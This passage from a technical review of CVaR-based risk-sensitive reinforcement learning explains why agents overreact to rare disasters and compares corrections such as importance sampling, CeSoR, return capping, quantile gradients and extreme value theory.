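This error ends by itself. The first disaster comes after 100 tries on average, and in 98% of cases it comes early enough to make the agent that pools its data switch to the safe action immediately. In the other 2%, the agent switches after a later disaster.

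Which error is worse depends on how much damage a disaster does. The reckless agent loses 100 points at least once before it corrects its error. The overcautious agent in the original example gives up 4.9 points of mean return in every episode for as long as it runs, so its total loss exceeds 100 points after 21 episodes. This comparison assumes that the agent can continue after a disaster. If a disaster destroys the robot, the reckless agent corrects its optimistic error too late.

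### Switching back and forth

An agent that uses only recent data will eventually return to a risky action after a disaster. Suppose it estimates CVaR from its last 100 episodes and takes the risky action whenever they contain no disaster. On average, it takes the risky action for 1,000 episodes before a disaster occurs, then takes the safe action for 100 episodes until the disaster is no longer in its data. It therefore spends about 9% of its time avoiding the risky action, even though that action is better.

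The estimate gets worse during this avoidance, although nothing bad is happening, because the oldest tries drop out of the data first. These are harmless, while the disaster is the most recent try and drops out last. The estimate is −20 just after the disaster, −40 when only 50 risky tries remain, and −100 when 20 or fewer remain. When the disaster drops out too, the agent changes its behaviour abruptly without having learned anything new about the risky action.

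A somewhat longer memory increases avoidance. If the agent learns from its last 300 episodes, each disaster leads to 300 episodes of avoidance, and the agent spends 23% of its time avoiding the risky option. A single disaster stops causing avoidance only when the data contain more than 400 risky tries.

A constant step size has a similar effect, because old returns gradually lose their influence. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016) describes an action with two possible outcomes, each of which occurs in long runs. If the learner's step size never shrinks, its estimate of the action's value moves toward whichever outcome is current and never settles.

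Smoothing estimates across batches reduces the switching. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) does this for the quantile that its policy-gradient method needs, because a quantile from the latest batch alone varies too much, especially when batches are small. At each update, the estimate moves only part of the way towards the new value. If the agent in the running example moved its CVaR estimate a tenth of the way each time, a batch with one disaster would lower it from 0 to −2, and the agent would continue with the risky action. Three such batches in a row would be needed to push the estimate below −5. However, smoothing also slows the agent's response when the action really is dangerous.

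### Exploration and replay buffers

Exploration weakens the loop because it gives the agent new data about actions it would otherwise avoid. In ε-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent chooses at random in a share ε of its decisions. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, an agent that prefers the safe action still takes the risky one in 5% of episodes. If it has seen one disaster in 100 tries of the risky action, it needs just over 300 more tries without a disaster to correct its ranking. Those tries take about 6,000 episodes, with a 26% chance that another disaster occurs and prolongs the avoidance. Many agents reduce ε during training, which slows the correction further.

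In *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, Kim and Min (2026) also explore different degrees of caution. Their agent chooses actions to minimize its expected shortfall below a threshold η, as in the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. At the start of each episode, it draws η at random around its current best value, and the variation typically shrinks during training. Kim and Min introduced these random draws to counter blindness to success, but they can also interrupt the hot stove effect.

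Suppose the agent in the running example has settled on the safe action, so its threshold is −5. The safe action then has no shortfall, while the risky action's expected shortfall is positive however rare its disasters are. If the agent wrongly estimates the disaster probability at 0.01, it still chooses the risky action at any threshold above about −4.04. When starting thresholds vary randomly around −5 with a standard deviation of 1, about 17% of episodes start above that level. The agent therefore tries the risky action more than three times as often as it would with ε = 0.1. Another remedy is to raise the estimates of rarely tried actions. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) found in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* that this produces good CVaR policies faster than simpler exploration.

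Many agents keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train the critic on random samples from it. Replay makes better use of the data but adds no information. If the buffer holds 100 tries of the risky action, one of them a disaster, training on them repeatedly moves the critic towards a CVaR of −20. Once the buffer is full, new transitions replace the oldest, so an avoided action eventually disappears from it. A critic that stores a separate entry for each action then keeps its last estimate. In a neural network, whose outputs share parameters, the estimate can drift as the network trains on other actions.

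Replay buffers cause another problem for agents that track a threshold. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, store the current threshold with each transition. They note that the stored threshold may no longer suit the policy once the return distribution has changed, and leave this as an open problem. Kim and Min instead store the rewards collected so far, which do not depend on the threshold.

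### Per-step CVaR and the CVaR of the whole return

An agent can also be too avoidant with perfect estimates if it chooses the action with the best CVaR at every step. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, give an example with two decisions in a row and α = 0.1. Each time, the agent can accept a guaranteed −5 or take a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1.

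At the second decision, the losing outcome makes up all of the worst 10%, so the gamble has a CVaR of −10 and the agent accepts −5 instead. Because the agent will accept −5 at the second decision, gambling at the first would give a total CVaR of −15, while accepting −5 would give −10. The agent therefore accepts −5 both times, and its return is always −10.

If it gambled both times, it would get 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. Only a tenth of the worst 10% of episodes would then contain two losses, and the CVaR would be

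$$\frac{0.01\times(-20)+0.09\times 90}{0.1}=79$$

(The paper's table gives 7.9, apparently because it omits the division by α.) The per-step rule evaluates the second gamble on its own, so it doesn't account for how a win in one usually makes up for a loss in the other.

The rule can also make the agent take too much risk. Suppose that the agent loses 50 points by chance in half of all episodes and faces the choice from the running example in the other half. At the moment of choice, the risky action has the better CVaR, so the agent takes it. But the worst 5% of all episodes consists of 50-point losses and any disasters. The safe action's loss of 5 is too small to be in that tail, so the CVaR of the whole return is −50 with the safe action. With the risky action it is −50.5, because a disaster occurs in 0.05% of episodes.

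Lim and Malik test the per-step rule on a task with three decisions. Each decision is a choice between two normally distributed rewards, a riskier one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. For tail fractions between roughly 0.65 and 0.8, the optimal policy takes the riskier reward all three times, while the per-step rule takes the safer one at the last decision.

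Lim and Malik's alternative starts with the α-quantile of the predicted return as a threshold and subtracts each reward as it arrives (with an adjustment for discounting). The agent then chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the remaining threshold. In the two-gamble example, the threshold starts at 90 if the agent plans to gamble twice. After a loss of 10, it rises to 100. The expected shortfall is then 11 for the second gamble and 105 for the certain −5, so the agent gambles again. Lim and Malik have not proved that learning with this rule always converges to the optimal policy.

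In their tests on stock options, this agent had a better CVaR than the per-step rule, and the difference was largest for small tail fractions. On the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25 and three random seeds, the per-step agent had a lower mean and CVaR than a risk-neutral agent after 30 million training steps. They caution that longer training might change this result.

A designer may want strict caution at every step. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) optimizes an iterated CVaR, which applies the risk measure to the remaining rewards at each step. Du, Wang and Huang intend it for tasks such as flying an unmanned helicopter near workers, where a failure at any stage could be fatal. With this objective, refusing both gambles in Zhou and colleagues' example is optimal, and it is a mistake only if the designer wanted the best CVaR of the whole return.

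### Finding the cause of avoidance

Some avoidance is correct even when the objective is the CVaR of the whole return. In a betting game that Mead and colleagues use, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest mean but leaves the agent with nothing in 74% of games, so at α = 0.2 its CVaR is 0 tokens. An agent that bets much less is following its objective. But never betting is too cautious, because it gives a CVaR of 16 tokens, while betting two tokens each time gives about 17.6.

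An agent is not overreacting if the exact CVaR-optimal policy avoids the same actions. In a small environment with known probabilities, a researcher can compute this policy by finding the smallest expected shortfall below each possible threshold and then choosing the threshold that gives the best CVaR. The state used in this calculation must include the rewards collected so far.

If the agent avoids an action more than the optimal policy does, the next step is to give it more tail data while keeping the objective fixed. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 would provide four times as many tail samples, but it would also change which policy is optimal. The researcher should instead run more episodes and make the agent take the avoided action in some of them. Longer training alone can't reveal the hot stove effect, because an agent that avoids an action collects no new data about it.

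The increase has to be large. In the running example, an agent that compares the two actions once, after a fixed number of tries, ranks them wrongly with these probabilities:

| Tries of the risky action | Probability of wrongly preferring the safe action |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% |
| 4,000 | 0.3% |

Tripling the data makes the error more common, because the sample is more likely to include a disaster and one is still enough to change the ranking. Even ten times as much data barely helps. A researcher who stopped there could wrongly conclude that estimation error was not the cause, so the test needs several sample sizes and many random seeds.

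If the avoidance persists even with plenty of data, the researcher can replace the agent's estimates with exact return distributions, or its sampled gradient with the exact gradient. This distinguishes errors in the critic's representation from failures of the decision rule or the optimisation.

| Cause of the avoidance | More than the optimal policy? | With ample data on the avoided action | With exact distributions or gradients |
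|---|---|---|---|
| The objective requires it | no | remains | remains |
| Too few tail samples | yes | disappears | disappears |
| A critic with too few quantiles | yes | can remain | disappears |
| Per-step rule or local optimum | yes | remains | remains |

In larger tasks nobody can compute the optimal policy, but finding a policy with a better CVaR is enough to show that the agent's policy is suboptimal. In the server task of Greenberg and colleagues, for example, CeSoR achieved a better CVaR than GCVaR. Training GCVaR on that task with much larger batches and the same tail fraction would show how much of its excessive caution came from having so few useful episodes per update.

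## Corrections that collect or use tail data more efficiently

A trainer who controls the environment can make bad conditions more common during training, which gives the agent more tail data. Other methods instead change the objective or the form of the policy so that the agent also learns from episodes outside the tail. These methods can fix optimisation failures, but they do not give the agent more tail data.

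### Sampling disasters more often

Importance sampling draws rare events more often than they really occur and gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. The weight is the event's true probability divided by its probability in training.

In the running example, suppose a simulator raises the probability of disaster from 0.001 to 0.2. Each disaster then has a weight of 1/200. A batch of 100 tries contains 20 disasters on average, and each lowers the CVaR estimate by 0.1 instead of 20. The estimate still averages −2, but its standard deviation falls from 6.3 to 0.4. Ordinary sampling would need about 25,000 tries for the same precision.

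| Disaster rate in training | Weight of each disaster | Standard deviation of the estimate | Probability of wrongly preferring the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (true rate) | 1 | 6.3 | 9.5% |
| 2% | 1/20 | 1.4 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1/200 | 0.4 | under one in a billion |

Sampling directly from the worst 5% of outcomes gives a disaster rate of 2%, because disasters account for 0.1 of those 5 percentage points. This reduces the variance by a factor of about 20, or 1/α, which matches the result Greenberg and colleagues proved for policy gradients. A disaster rate of 20% reduces the variance further because the harmless outcomes in the tail add nothing to the estimate.

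However, the trainer must know the true probability of disaster to compute the weights. If the trainer believes this probability is 0.003, each disaster gets three times the correct weight and the estimate averages −6. The agent then wrongly prefers the safe action in 81% of batches, and more simulated episodes would bring that figure closer to 100%. Importance sampling therefore removes the noise of a small sample but not epistemic uncertainty about how often disasters happen.

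### The CeSoR algorithm

In many tasks the trainer doesn't know in advance which conditions are bad, so CeSoR learns this during training. The trainer first describes the controllable conditions of an episode with a probability distribution that has adjustable parameters. In the Guarded Maze, the parameters are the probability that the guard is present and the average payment. In the driving task, they are the probabilities of the leader's five manoeuvres.

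Each update uses 400 episodes and has four steps:

1. The sampler draws the conditions for 80 reference episodes from the original distribution and those for the other 320 from its current one.
2. Reference episodes get a weight of 1. The others get the original probability of their conditions divided by the sampler's probability, but never less than 1/5 or more than 5.
3. The sampler refits its distribution to the conditions of the worst episodes. It uses about the worst 20% at first, because the worst 1% or 5% would be too few for a reliable fit. Once more than 20% of its episodes fall below the α-quantile of the reference returns, it uses all of those.
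4. The agent updates its policy with the weighted GCVaR formula, using a larger tail fraction α′ in place of α.

The third step is the cross-entropy method, a general technique for finding rare events by repeatedly refitting a distribution to the most extreme samples. The tail fraction in the fourth step follows a fixed schedule:

$$\alpha'=\max\left\{\alpha,\ 1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8M}\right\}$$

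Here m is the number of the current update and M is the total number of updates. Training starts risk-neutral, with α′ close to 1, and α′ reaches the target α after 80% of the updates. In the maze, where M = 250 and α = 0.05, α′ is 0.525 at update 100 and 0.05 from update 200 onwards.

The reference episodes keep the agent exposed to all conditions, because conditions that are dangerous for an early policy may be harmless for a later one. The same episodes also provide the quantile for the policy update. With α = 0.01, this quantile is the worst of 80 returns, so it remains noisy even when the sampler supplies many tail episodes. The variance result assumes that the quantile error is negligible, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in practice is smaller than 1/α.

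In the driving task, the sampler learned to produce more turns and emergency stops, until the average training return matched the CVaR at α = 0.01 under the original conditions.

### Why CeSoR needs both parts

In the maze, an agent trained with only the sampler did not learn from successful episodes, because episodes on the long path stay outside the tail no matter how often a guard appears. With only the schedule, the agent learned to take the short path.

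Greenberg and colleagues argue that the sampler preserves risk aversion while α′ is large, because the agent meets the guard more often. But exact weights would cancel this effect on average, since ten times as many guards would each count a tenth as much. The extra caution probably comes from the limits on the weights. A condition with a correct weight of 1/20 gets 1/5 instead, so it counts four times as much as it should. This pessimistic error is useful early on because it offsets the schedule's reduced risk aversion. The limits still apply once α′ reaches α, and can then distort the gradient if the tail mixes heavily oversampled conditions with ordinary ones.

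CeSoR addresses both estimation error and the optimisation failure. It also passes the test for reduced overreaction, since in the server task its policy rented fewer servers than GCVaR's and had a better CVaR. But in all three of its tasks, the share of episodes with the bad event was about 1.4 to 4 times the tail fraction.

The sampler can fail when the event is much rarer. In the running example, the 5% quantile is 0 and no return exceeds 0, so the sampler would count every episode as part of the tail and refit its distribution to roughly the original one. A trainer who already knows about the disaster would have to raise its probability by hand.

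The sampler also controls the conditions the agent faces but not the actions it takes. Once the maze agent avoided the short path, the guard no longer affected its returns, and the sampler drifted back to the original distribution. If an agent has wrongly abandoned an action, making that action's disasters more common gives it no new data. And the trainer needs some control over the environment, such as choosing the hours at which a self-driving car collects data. Disasters that depend on conditions the trainer can't control stay as rare as before.

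### Oversampling difficult tasks

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of sampler for agents that must adapt to new tasks, such as controlling simulated robots with different body masses. Its method, RoML, aims to maximize average return over the worst 5% of tasks. It uses weights only to locate this tail, and the agent learns from the oversampled tasks at full weight. RoML therefore optimizes CVaR only as accurately as the sampler reproduces the tail.

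Adding RoML to two existing learning algorithms improved the CVaR in all 18 experiments and the mean in five, with 30 random seeds per experiment. The CVaR rose from 1,072 to 1,259 for a running robot with variable mass, but only from 1,140 to 1,141 in another experiment. A version that discarded all but the worst 5% of tasks scored 38 on the variable-mass robot, which is strong evidence that oversampling works better than discarding. CeSoR, which was not designed for agents that adapt to new tasks, scored 902 on the same robot, less than the risk-neutral algorithm.

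### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

When the trainer cannot control the environment, the agent can still make better use of its ordinary episodes. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* keeps the CVaR objective but builds the policy from two parts:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+\big(1-w(s)\big)\,\pi^{n}(a\mid s)$$

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The CVaR policy gradient trains w and π′ on the worst episodes, while a separate algorithm trains πⁿ on stored data from all episodes. Because πⁿ often reaches the goal, the worst returns are less likely to be identical, and so the gradient is less likely to vanish.

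The method assumes that the agent needs to be risk-averse only in some states. This holds in the paper's small maze, where a shortcut has a very noisy reward. Most of the safe path uses the same moves as the risk-neutral policy, and after training w was high only near the start of the maze. With α = 0.1, 50 episodes per update and 10 seeds, the mixture learned the safe path, while the ordinary CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. However, the mixture had been given the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance.

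They also tested simulated robots that could move in either direction and received noisy rewards on one side. In two of these tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, each update used 15 episodes, so at α = 0.2 the tail contained only three. Robots trained with the ordinary gradient stayed near their starting point, while those trained with the mixture moved away from the noisy side. The main results are the robots' final positions, not their CVaR. Luo and Delage later left out both tasks because a policy can earn high returns there by wandering near the origin, which makes it unclear what counts as risk-averse behaviour.

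The assumption fails when caution requires the opposite of the risk-neutral action. Mead and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. They added a random reward for landing on the right, with a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation of 100. The CVaR-optimal policy lands on the left, but the mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy, which lands on the right.

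In the running example, the mixture can also remain too cautious. Suppose πⁿ always takes the risky action and π′ starts by choosing at random. The mixture then takes the risky action with probability 1 − w/2. The CVaR gradient points towards the risky action only when this probability is above about 0.951, so the agent still drifts towards the safe action unless w starts below about 0.1. The mixture addresses only the optimisation failure, because the CVaR gradient still uses the same αN episodes.

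### Return capping

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but treat all returns above a cap C as equal to C. The agent then maximizes the ordinary mean of the capped returns:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min(R,C)\big]$$

If C is the α-quantile of the CVaR-optimal policy's return, any policy that maximizes the capped mean E[min(R, C)] is also CVaR-optimal. The worst α share of episodes contributes at most α times the best possible CVaR to this mean, and the rest contribute at most (1 − α)C. The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits, so any policy that maximizes the capped mean must reach them too. Since min(R, C) equals C minus the shortfall below C, maximizing the capped mean is equivalent to maximizing Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula with the threshold fixed at its best value.

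In the running example, the CVaR-optimal policy always takes the risky action, so the correct cap is 0. The table shows how the capped means change with the cap.

| Cap | Risky action | Safe action | Action with the higher capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −5 | risky |
| −4.8 | −4.895 | −5 | risky |
| −5 | −5.095 | −5 | safe |

With a cap of 0, the capped mean improves steadily as the agent takes the risky action more often, so optimizing it doesn't stall at the poor intermediate policies, as following the CVaR gradient does.

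However, the agent doesn't know the correct cap. The algorithm moves the cap towards the α-quantile of the current policy's returns. If the agent mostly takes the safe action, this quantile is −5, and at that cap the safe action looks better. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the cap, usually slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. A minimum of −4.8 would be enough here, but the risky action's advantage would be only about 0.1 points per episode, while a single disaster loses 95 points. The agent would need many episodes to detect that advantage.

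Setting a high cap as a precaution can cause the opposite error. If the probability of disaster were 0.003, the safe action would have the better CVaR and the correct cap would be −5. With a cap of 0, the agent would choose the risky action. Return capping fixes the optimisation failure if the cap is right, but choosing the cap requires knowledge of the tail, and capping does not increase the number of disasters the agent observes.

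In a harder version of the Guarded Maze, without the 32-point limit on step penalties, all six runs of return capping found the CVaR-optimal path. CVaR-PPO, a stronger baseline that applies the PPO algorithm to only the worst episodes, found the optimal path in two of its six runs, took the short path in one, and never reached the goal in the other three. None of the GCVaR runs reached the goal.

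In the betting game, GCVaR learned to bet almost nothing, while return capping bet more and achieved a better CVaR. In Lunar Lander, both CVaR-PPO and return capping landed on the correct side, but CVaR-PPO remained very conservative and had a worse CVaR. Both results are direct evidence that return capping can reduce avoidance without worsening CVaR. However, the usual minimum cap did not work reliably in Lunar Lander, so the researchers instead used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, and learning that policy took another 400,000 training steps.

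In both mazes, setting the minimum cap to the theoretically correct value unexpectedly gave worse results than setting it lower, because the agent settled on the short path before it had discovered the long one. Equivalent objectives have the same best policies, but an agent may still fail to find them.

### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage add a second gradient for the same objective. CVaR is the average of the quantiles between levels 0 and α, so they maximize

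$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[q_u(R)\big]$$

where ω is between 0 and 1 and u is a random level between 0 and α. Both terms have the same value, so ω doesn't change which policy is best. It changes only how the agent estimates the gradient. The first term uses the GCVaR formula. The second uses a distributional critic, which can learn from every step of every episode.

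For each episode, the agent draws a quantile level u and takes the critic's predicted return at that level as its target. After each reward, it subtracts the reward from the target, adjusts for discounting, and finds the level at which the critic's prediction for the next state matches the remainder. If the agent has been lucky, the new level is lower. The quantile loss then measures whether the action led to a better or worse outcome than the critic predicted at that level.

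The method searches for a policy that depends only on the current state, and the paper assumes continuous returns. Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. They point out that ω can shrink to zero during training, in which case the convergence guarantees of the CVaR gradient no longer apply.

The agent can still get stuck when quantiles are tied. In the running example, suppose it takes each action half the time and its critic is exact. Almost all the quantiles up to level 0.05 are then −5, and the plain quantile loss depends only on whether a return falls below that value. A harmless outcome of the risky action earns no more credit than the safe action, while a disaster counts against the risky action. The quantile gradient, like the CVaR gradient, would therefore favour the safe action. The method also relies on the lowest quantiles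 of a distributional critic, which can miss rare disasters.

The experiments used three small tasks, 20 episodes per update and 10 random seeds. In the maze, at α = 0.1, only two episodes per update fall in the tail. GCVaR failed there, while the new method quickly learned the safe path. Return capping also earned high returns but did not take the safe path with every seed, even though the researchers supplied the correct cap. In Lunar Lander, at α = 0.2, the new method had the highest CVaR and was the only one that almost always landed on the safe side. In a pendulum-balancing task, it earned high returns and usually avoided the noisy region, while return capping earned high returns but often entered that region.

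The maze result shows that the method overcame an optimisation failure. But the Lunar Lander and pendulum tests provide little evidence about overreaction. The extra reward in the noisy region had a mean of zero, so avoiding the region did not lower the agent's average reward, and more avoidance counted as success. An agent that also avoided worthwhile risks could have scored equally well.

### The predictive tail value function

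An agent can also learn the expected shortfall below a threshold η and choose actions to reduce it. In the usual version, the only reward comes at the end of the episode and equals minus the shortfall. This reward is zero in most episodes and doesn't show which step caused the loss.

Kim and Min replace it with two functions. Let y be the threshold minus the rewards collected so far, and let G be the sum of the remaining rewards. For each state, action and y, the agent learns

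$$f=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{G\le y\}\,G\big],\qquad g=P(G\le y)$$

Here g is the tail probability, the chance that the episode will end at or below the threshold. The predictive tail value f is the average remaining return, with all episodes that end above the threshold counted as zero. The expected shortfall is gy − f, so the agent chooses the action with the highest f − gy. The tail value follows a recursion similar to the one for ordinary value functions:

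$$f(s,y,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(s',y-r,a')+r\,g(s',y-r,a')\big]$$

Each reward now enters the estimate at the step where it occurs, multiplied by the probability that the episode ends in the tail. Successful episodes also contribute, because they help the agent estimate this probability. The agent then chooses the starting threshold η from a grid by maximizing αη + f − gη, where f and g are the values at the start for the best action.

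In the running example, this expression is −0.1 for a threshold of 0 and −0.25 for −5. Dividing by α gives −2 and −5, the CVaRs of the two actions. The agent compares the thresholds directly, so the poor policies in between do not trap it. But if it has seen one disaster in 100 tries, its estimate for the risky action is still −20. The method reduces the noise from assigning credit to individual steps, but not the noise from seeing too few disasters. The theory also assumes that no single return has positive probability, which the running example violates.

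Kim and Min tested the method at α = 0.1 in two small environments with known optimal policies, so the results show directly how far each policy was from optimal.

| Environment | CVaR of the risk-neutral policy | CVaR of the new method | Best possible CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid with obstacles | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The new method closed about 90% of the gap in the decision tree and half of it in the grid. In both environments it learned more steadily than the version that receives the shortfall at the end. The published results don't show whether the remaining gap in the grid comes from too much caution or too little.

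Kim and Min randomize the starting threshold, which makes the agent bolder in some episodes. In the decision tree, the random thresholds had a standard deviation of 3 for the first 500 episodes, then 2, then 1, and zero after 1,500 episodes. In the grid, agents that started from scratch failed to find a good path whether or not they varied the threshold. Agents that first trained on data from a risk-neutral policy succeeded, and varying the threshold made them faster and more consistent.

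Both environments were small enough for the agent to store a value for every combination of state, action and threshold. Luo and Delage tested an earlier policy-gradient version of the method with neural networks. It earned some reward in the maze at first but later failed, and it learned no reasonable policy in Lunar Lander. Luo and Delage suggest that the network may have had trouble predicting the tail probability from the rewards collected so far.

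## Corrections that model the tail: extreme value theory and bias-corrected estimators

When a trainer can't make disasters more common, an agent can still estimate how bad the rarest episodes are from its moderately bad ones. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, provides a model for this extrapolation. It is usually stated in terms of losses, which are returns with the sign flipped, so from here on larger numbers are worse and the tail is the upper end of the distribution. In the running example, the risky action has a CVaR of 2 and the safe action a CVaR of 5, so the risky action remains better. The tail fraction is still α.

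### Peaks over threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method starts with a threshold u that losses exceed fairly often, such as in 10% of episodes. The agent subtracts u from every loss above it and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses:

$$P(X-u\le y\mid X>u)\approx 1-\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

X is the loss of an episode and y is the size of the excess. The scale σ sets the size of a typical excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly larger excesses become rare. Far out in the tail, doubling the excess makes it about 32 times rarer if ξ = 0.2 but only about six times rarer if ξ = 0.4. A negative ξ means losses have a finite maximum. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies the model by showing that, for nearly all continuous distributions in common use, the distribution of the excesses approaches this form as the threshold rises.

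The agent can then calculate the CVaR for a much smaller tail fraction than the share of losses above the threshold:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right],\qquad s=\frac{P(X>u)}{\alpha}$$

The ratio s measures how far the agent extrapolates. If 10% of losses exceed u and α = 0.002, then s = 50. The formula requires s to be above 1. It also requires ξ to be below 1, because the CVaR is infinite for heavier tails. At ξ = 0 the fraction inside the brackets becomes the natural logarithm of s.

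The CVaR is the quantile plus the average excess over it. Under the model, the quantile is q = u + σ(s^ξ − 1)/ξ. Excesses over q again follow a generalised Pareto distribution with the same shape ξ but a larger scale, σ + ξ(q − u), so their average is this scale divided by 1 − ξ.

Suppose an agent has played 500 episodes, 50 of which lost more than u = 10, and the fit gives σ = 5. With α = 0.002, the tail contains one episode, so the sample CVaR is the worst loss. The model uses all 50 excesses. If ξ = 0.2, the quantile is about 40 and the CVaR about 53. If ξ = 0.4, the CVaR is about 97.

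An error of this size in ξ is quite likely. Troop and colleagues give the large-sample standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate as (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. With 50 excesses and a true ξ of 0.2, this is 0.17, so an estimate of 0.4 is just over one standard error too high. An agent that overestimates ξ also tends to underestimate σ, which offsets part of the error, but the typical CVaR estimate at ξ = 0.4 would still be about 83. If the alternative were a certain loss of 70, the agent would overreact by wrongly refusing the risky action. An estimate of ξ that is 0.2 too low would typically give a CVaR of about 39. The first CVaR estimate is about 29 points too high and the second about 15 too low, so symmetric errors in ξ would make the estimated CVaR pessimistic on average.

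More data makes extrapolation worthwhile, especially for heavy tails. The next table compares the large-sample standard deviations of the two estimates for 5,000 episodes, 500 of which exceed the threshold. It assumes that the excesses follow the model exactly.

| Shape ξ | True CVaR at α = 0.002 | Standard deviation of the sample CVaR | Standard deviation of the modelled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
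| 0.2 | 53 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 97 | 31 | 18 |

### The threshold and its bias

Real losses follow the model only approximately, so the agent has to compromise on the threshold. Raising it brings the distribution of the excesses closer to the Pareto form but leaves fewer excesses, which makes the estimates of ξ and σ less reliable.

How quickly the fit improves as the threshold rises depends on a number ρ, which is zero or negative. For many common heavy-tailed distributions, the remaining deviation from the Pareto form is proportional to the share of losses above the threshold raised to the power −ρ. Raising the threshold from the worst 10% of losses to the worst 1% reduces the deviation by a factor of 10 if ρ = −1, but by less than half if ρ = −0.25. Either way, the agent loses nine-tenths of its excesses, so the standard error of ξ roughly triples.

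Troop and colleagues allow a lower threshold by estimating the bias it causes and subtracting it. The bias has two sources. The excesses don't quite follow a Pareto distribution, so fitting one to them gives distorted values of ξ and σ. Even the best-fitting Pareto distribution also gives a somewhat wrong CVaR, because the true tail has a different form. Their correction for the shape is

$$\hat\xi_{\text{corrected}}=\hat\xi-\hat A\,\frac{1+\hat\xi}{(1-\hat\rho)(1+\hat\xi-\hat\rho)}$$

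where  is the estimated deviation from the Pareto form at the chosen threshold. With ξ̂ = 0.67, ρ̂ = −0.25 and  = 0.1, the correction lowers the shape to 0.60. The method corrects σ in a similar way, inserts both values into the CVaR formula and subtracts an estimate of the remaining model error. The deviation can have either sign, so this can make the agent more cautious or less.

The corrected estimate is unbiased in the limit of large samples, under technical conditions. It also has a large-sample confidence interval that is valid when ξ is between 1/2 and 1, unlike the usual interval for the sample CVaR.

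To test the method, Troop and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from each of 15 heavy-tailed distributions and estimated the CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.002. Sample sizes ranged from 5,000 to 50,000, so the tail contained 10 to 100 losses. An automatic procedure chose the threshold through a series of goodness-of-fit tests, and the losses above it made up 4% to 20% of the sample on average.

The corrected estimator had the lowest root-mean-square error everywhere except in a few cases with 5,000 losses. The plain sample CVaR was less biased for some distributions, but its variance was usually so high that its total error was larger. The correction helped most where ρ was close to zero, which is also where the uncorrected Pareto estimate was worst.

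The confidence intervals were less dependable. For most distributions, they contained the true CVaR in nearly 95% of samples, as intended. But for one with ρ = −0.25, they did so in only 73% of samples, even with 50,000 losses, so an agent that trusted them would be overconfident about its tail in more than a quarter of cases.

Few reinforcement learning agents have this many samples at each update. Greenberg and colleagues trained on 400 episodes at a time, so the worst 4% to 20% would provide 16 to 80 excesses. The correction also assumes a positive ξ, which implies unbounded losses, but an agent with bounded rewards and limited episode length has a finite worst loss. A heavy-tailed fit may still describe the observed losses well, but extrapolating it far enough would produce losses that cannot occur.

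### Bias correction by the bootstrap resampling method

The bootstrap needs no formula for the tail. The agent treats its N observed losses as the whole distribution, draws many new samples of size N from them with replacement, and calculates the CVaR of each. If these values average 10 points less than the CVaR of the original sample, the agent assumes its original estimate is also 10 points below the true CVaR and adds 10.

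This works only if the sample resembles the true distribution, which is least likely in the tail. In the running example, about 90% of batches of 100 contain no disaster. Resamples of those batches contain none either, so the estimated bias is zero and the corrected CVaR is still 0. If a batch contains one disaster, its sample CVaR is 20 and the CVaRs of its resamples average almost exactly 20, so the correction changes almost nothing. The sample CVaR has almost no bias in this example, so removing bias cannot help.

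The bias is large when the disaster probability and α are both 0.01. The true CVaR is then 100, but the sample CVaR from 100 episodes averages 63.

| Disasters in the batch | Probability | Sample CVaR | Corrected CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 100 | 137 |
| 2 | 18% | 100 | 113 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 100 | 100 to 105 |

The correction raises the average estimate to 80, which removes almost half the bias. But it does this by making correct estimates too pessimistic, and it leaves the estimate at 0 in batches without a disaster. In batches with one disaster, the corrected CVaR exceeds the largest possible loss. The standard deviation also rises, from 48 to 61. An agent comparing this action with a certain loss of 110 would choose correctly without the correction, but with it would overreact in more than half of batches.

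Resampling from a fitted distribution, rather than from the data itself, can produce losses larger than the largest observed one. Sadana and colleagues correct their entropic risk estimates by resampling from a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the data. The correction depends on the fitted tail, so a wrong tail shape leads to a wrong correction.

### A policy gradient with a modelled tail

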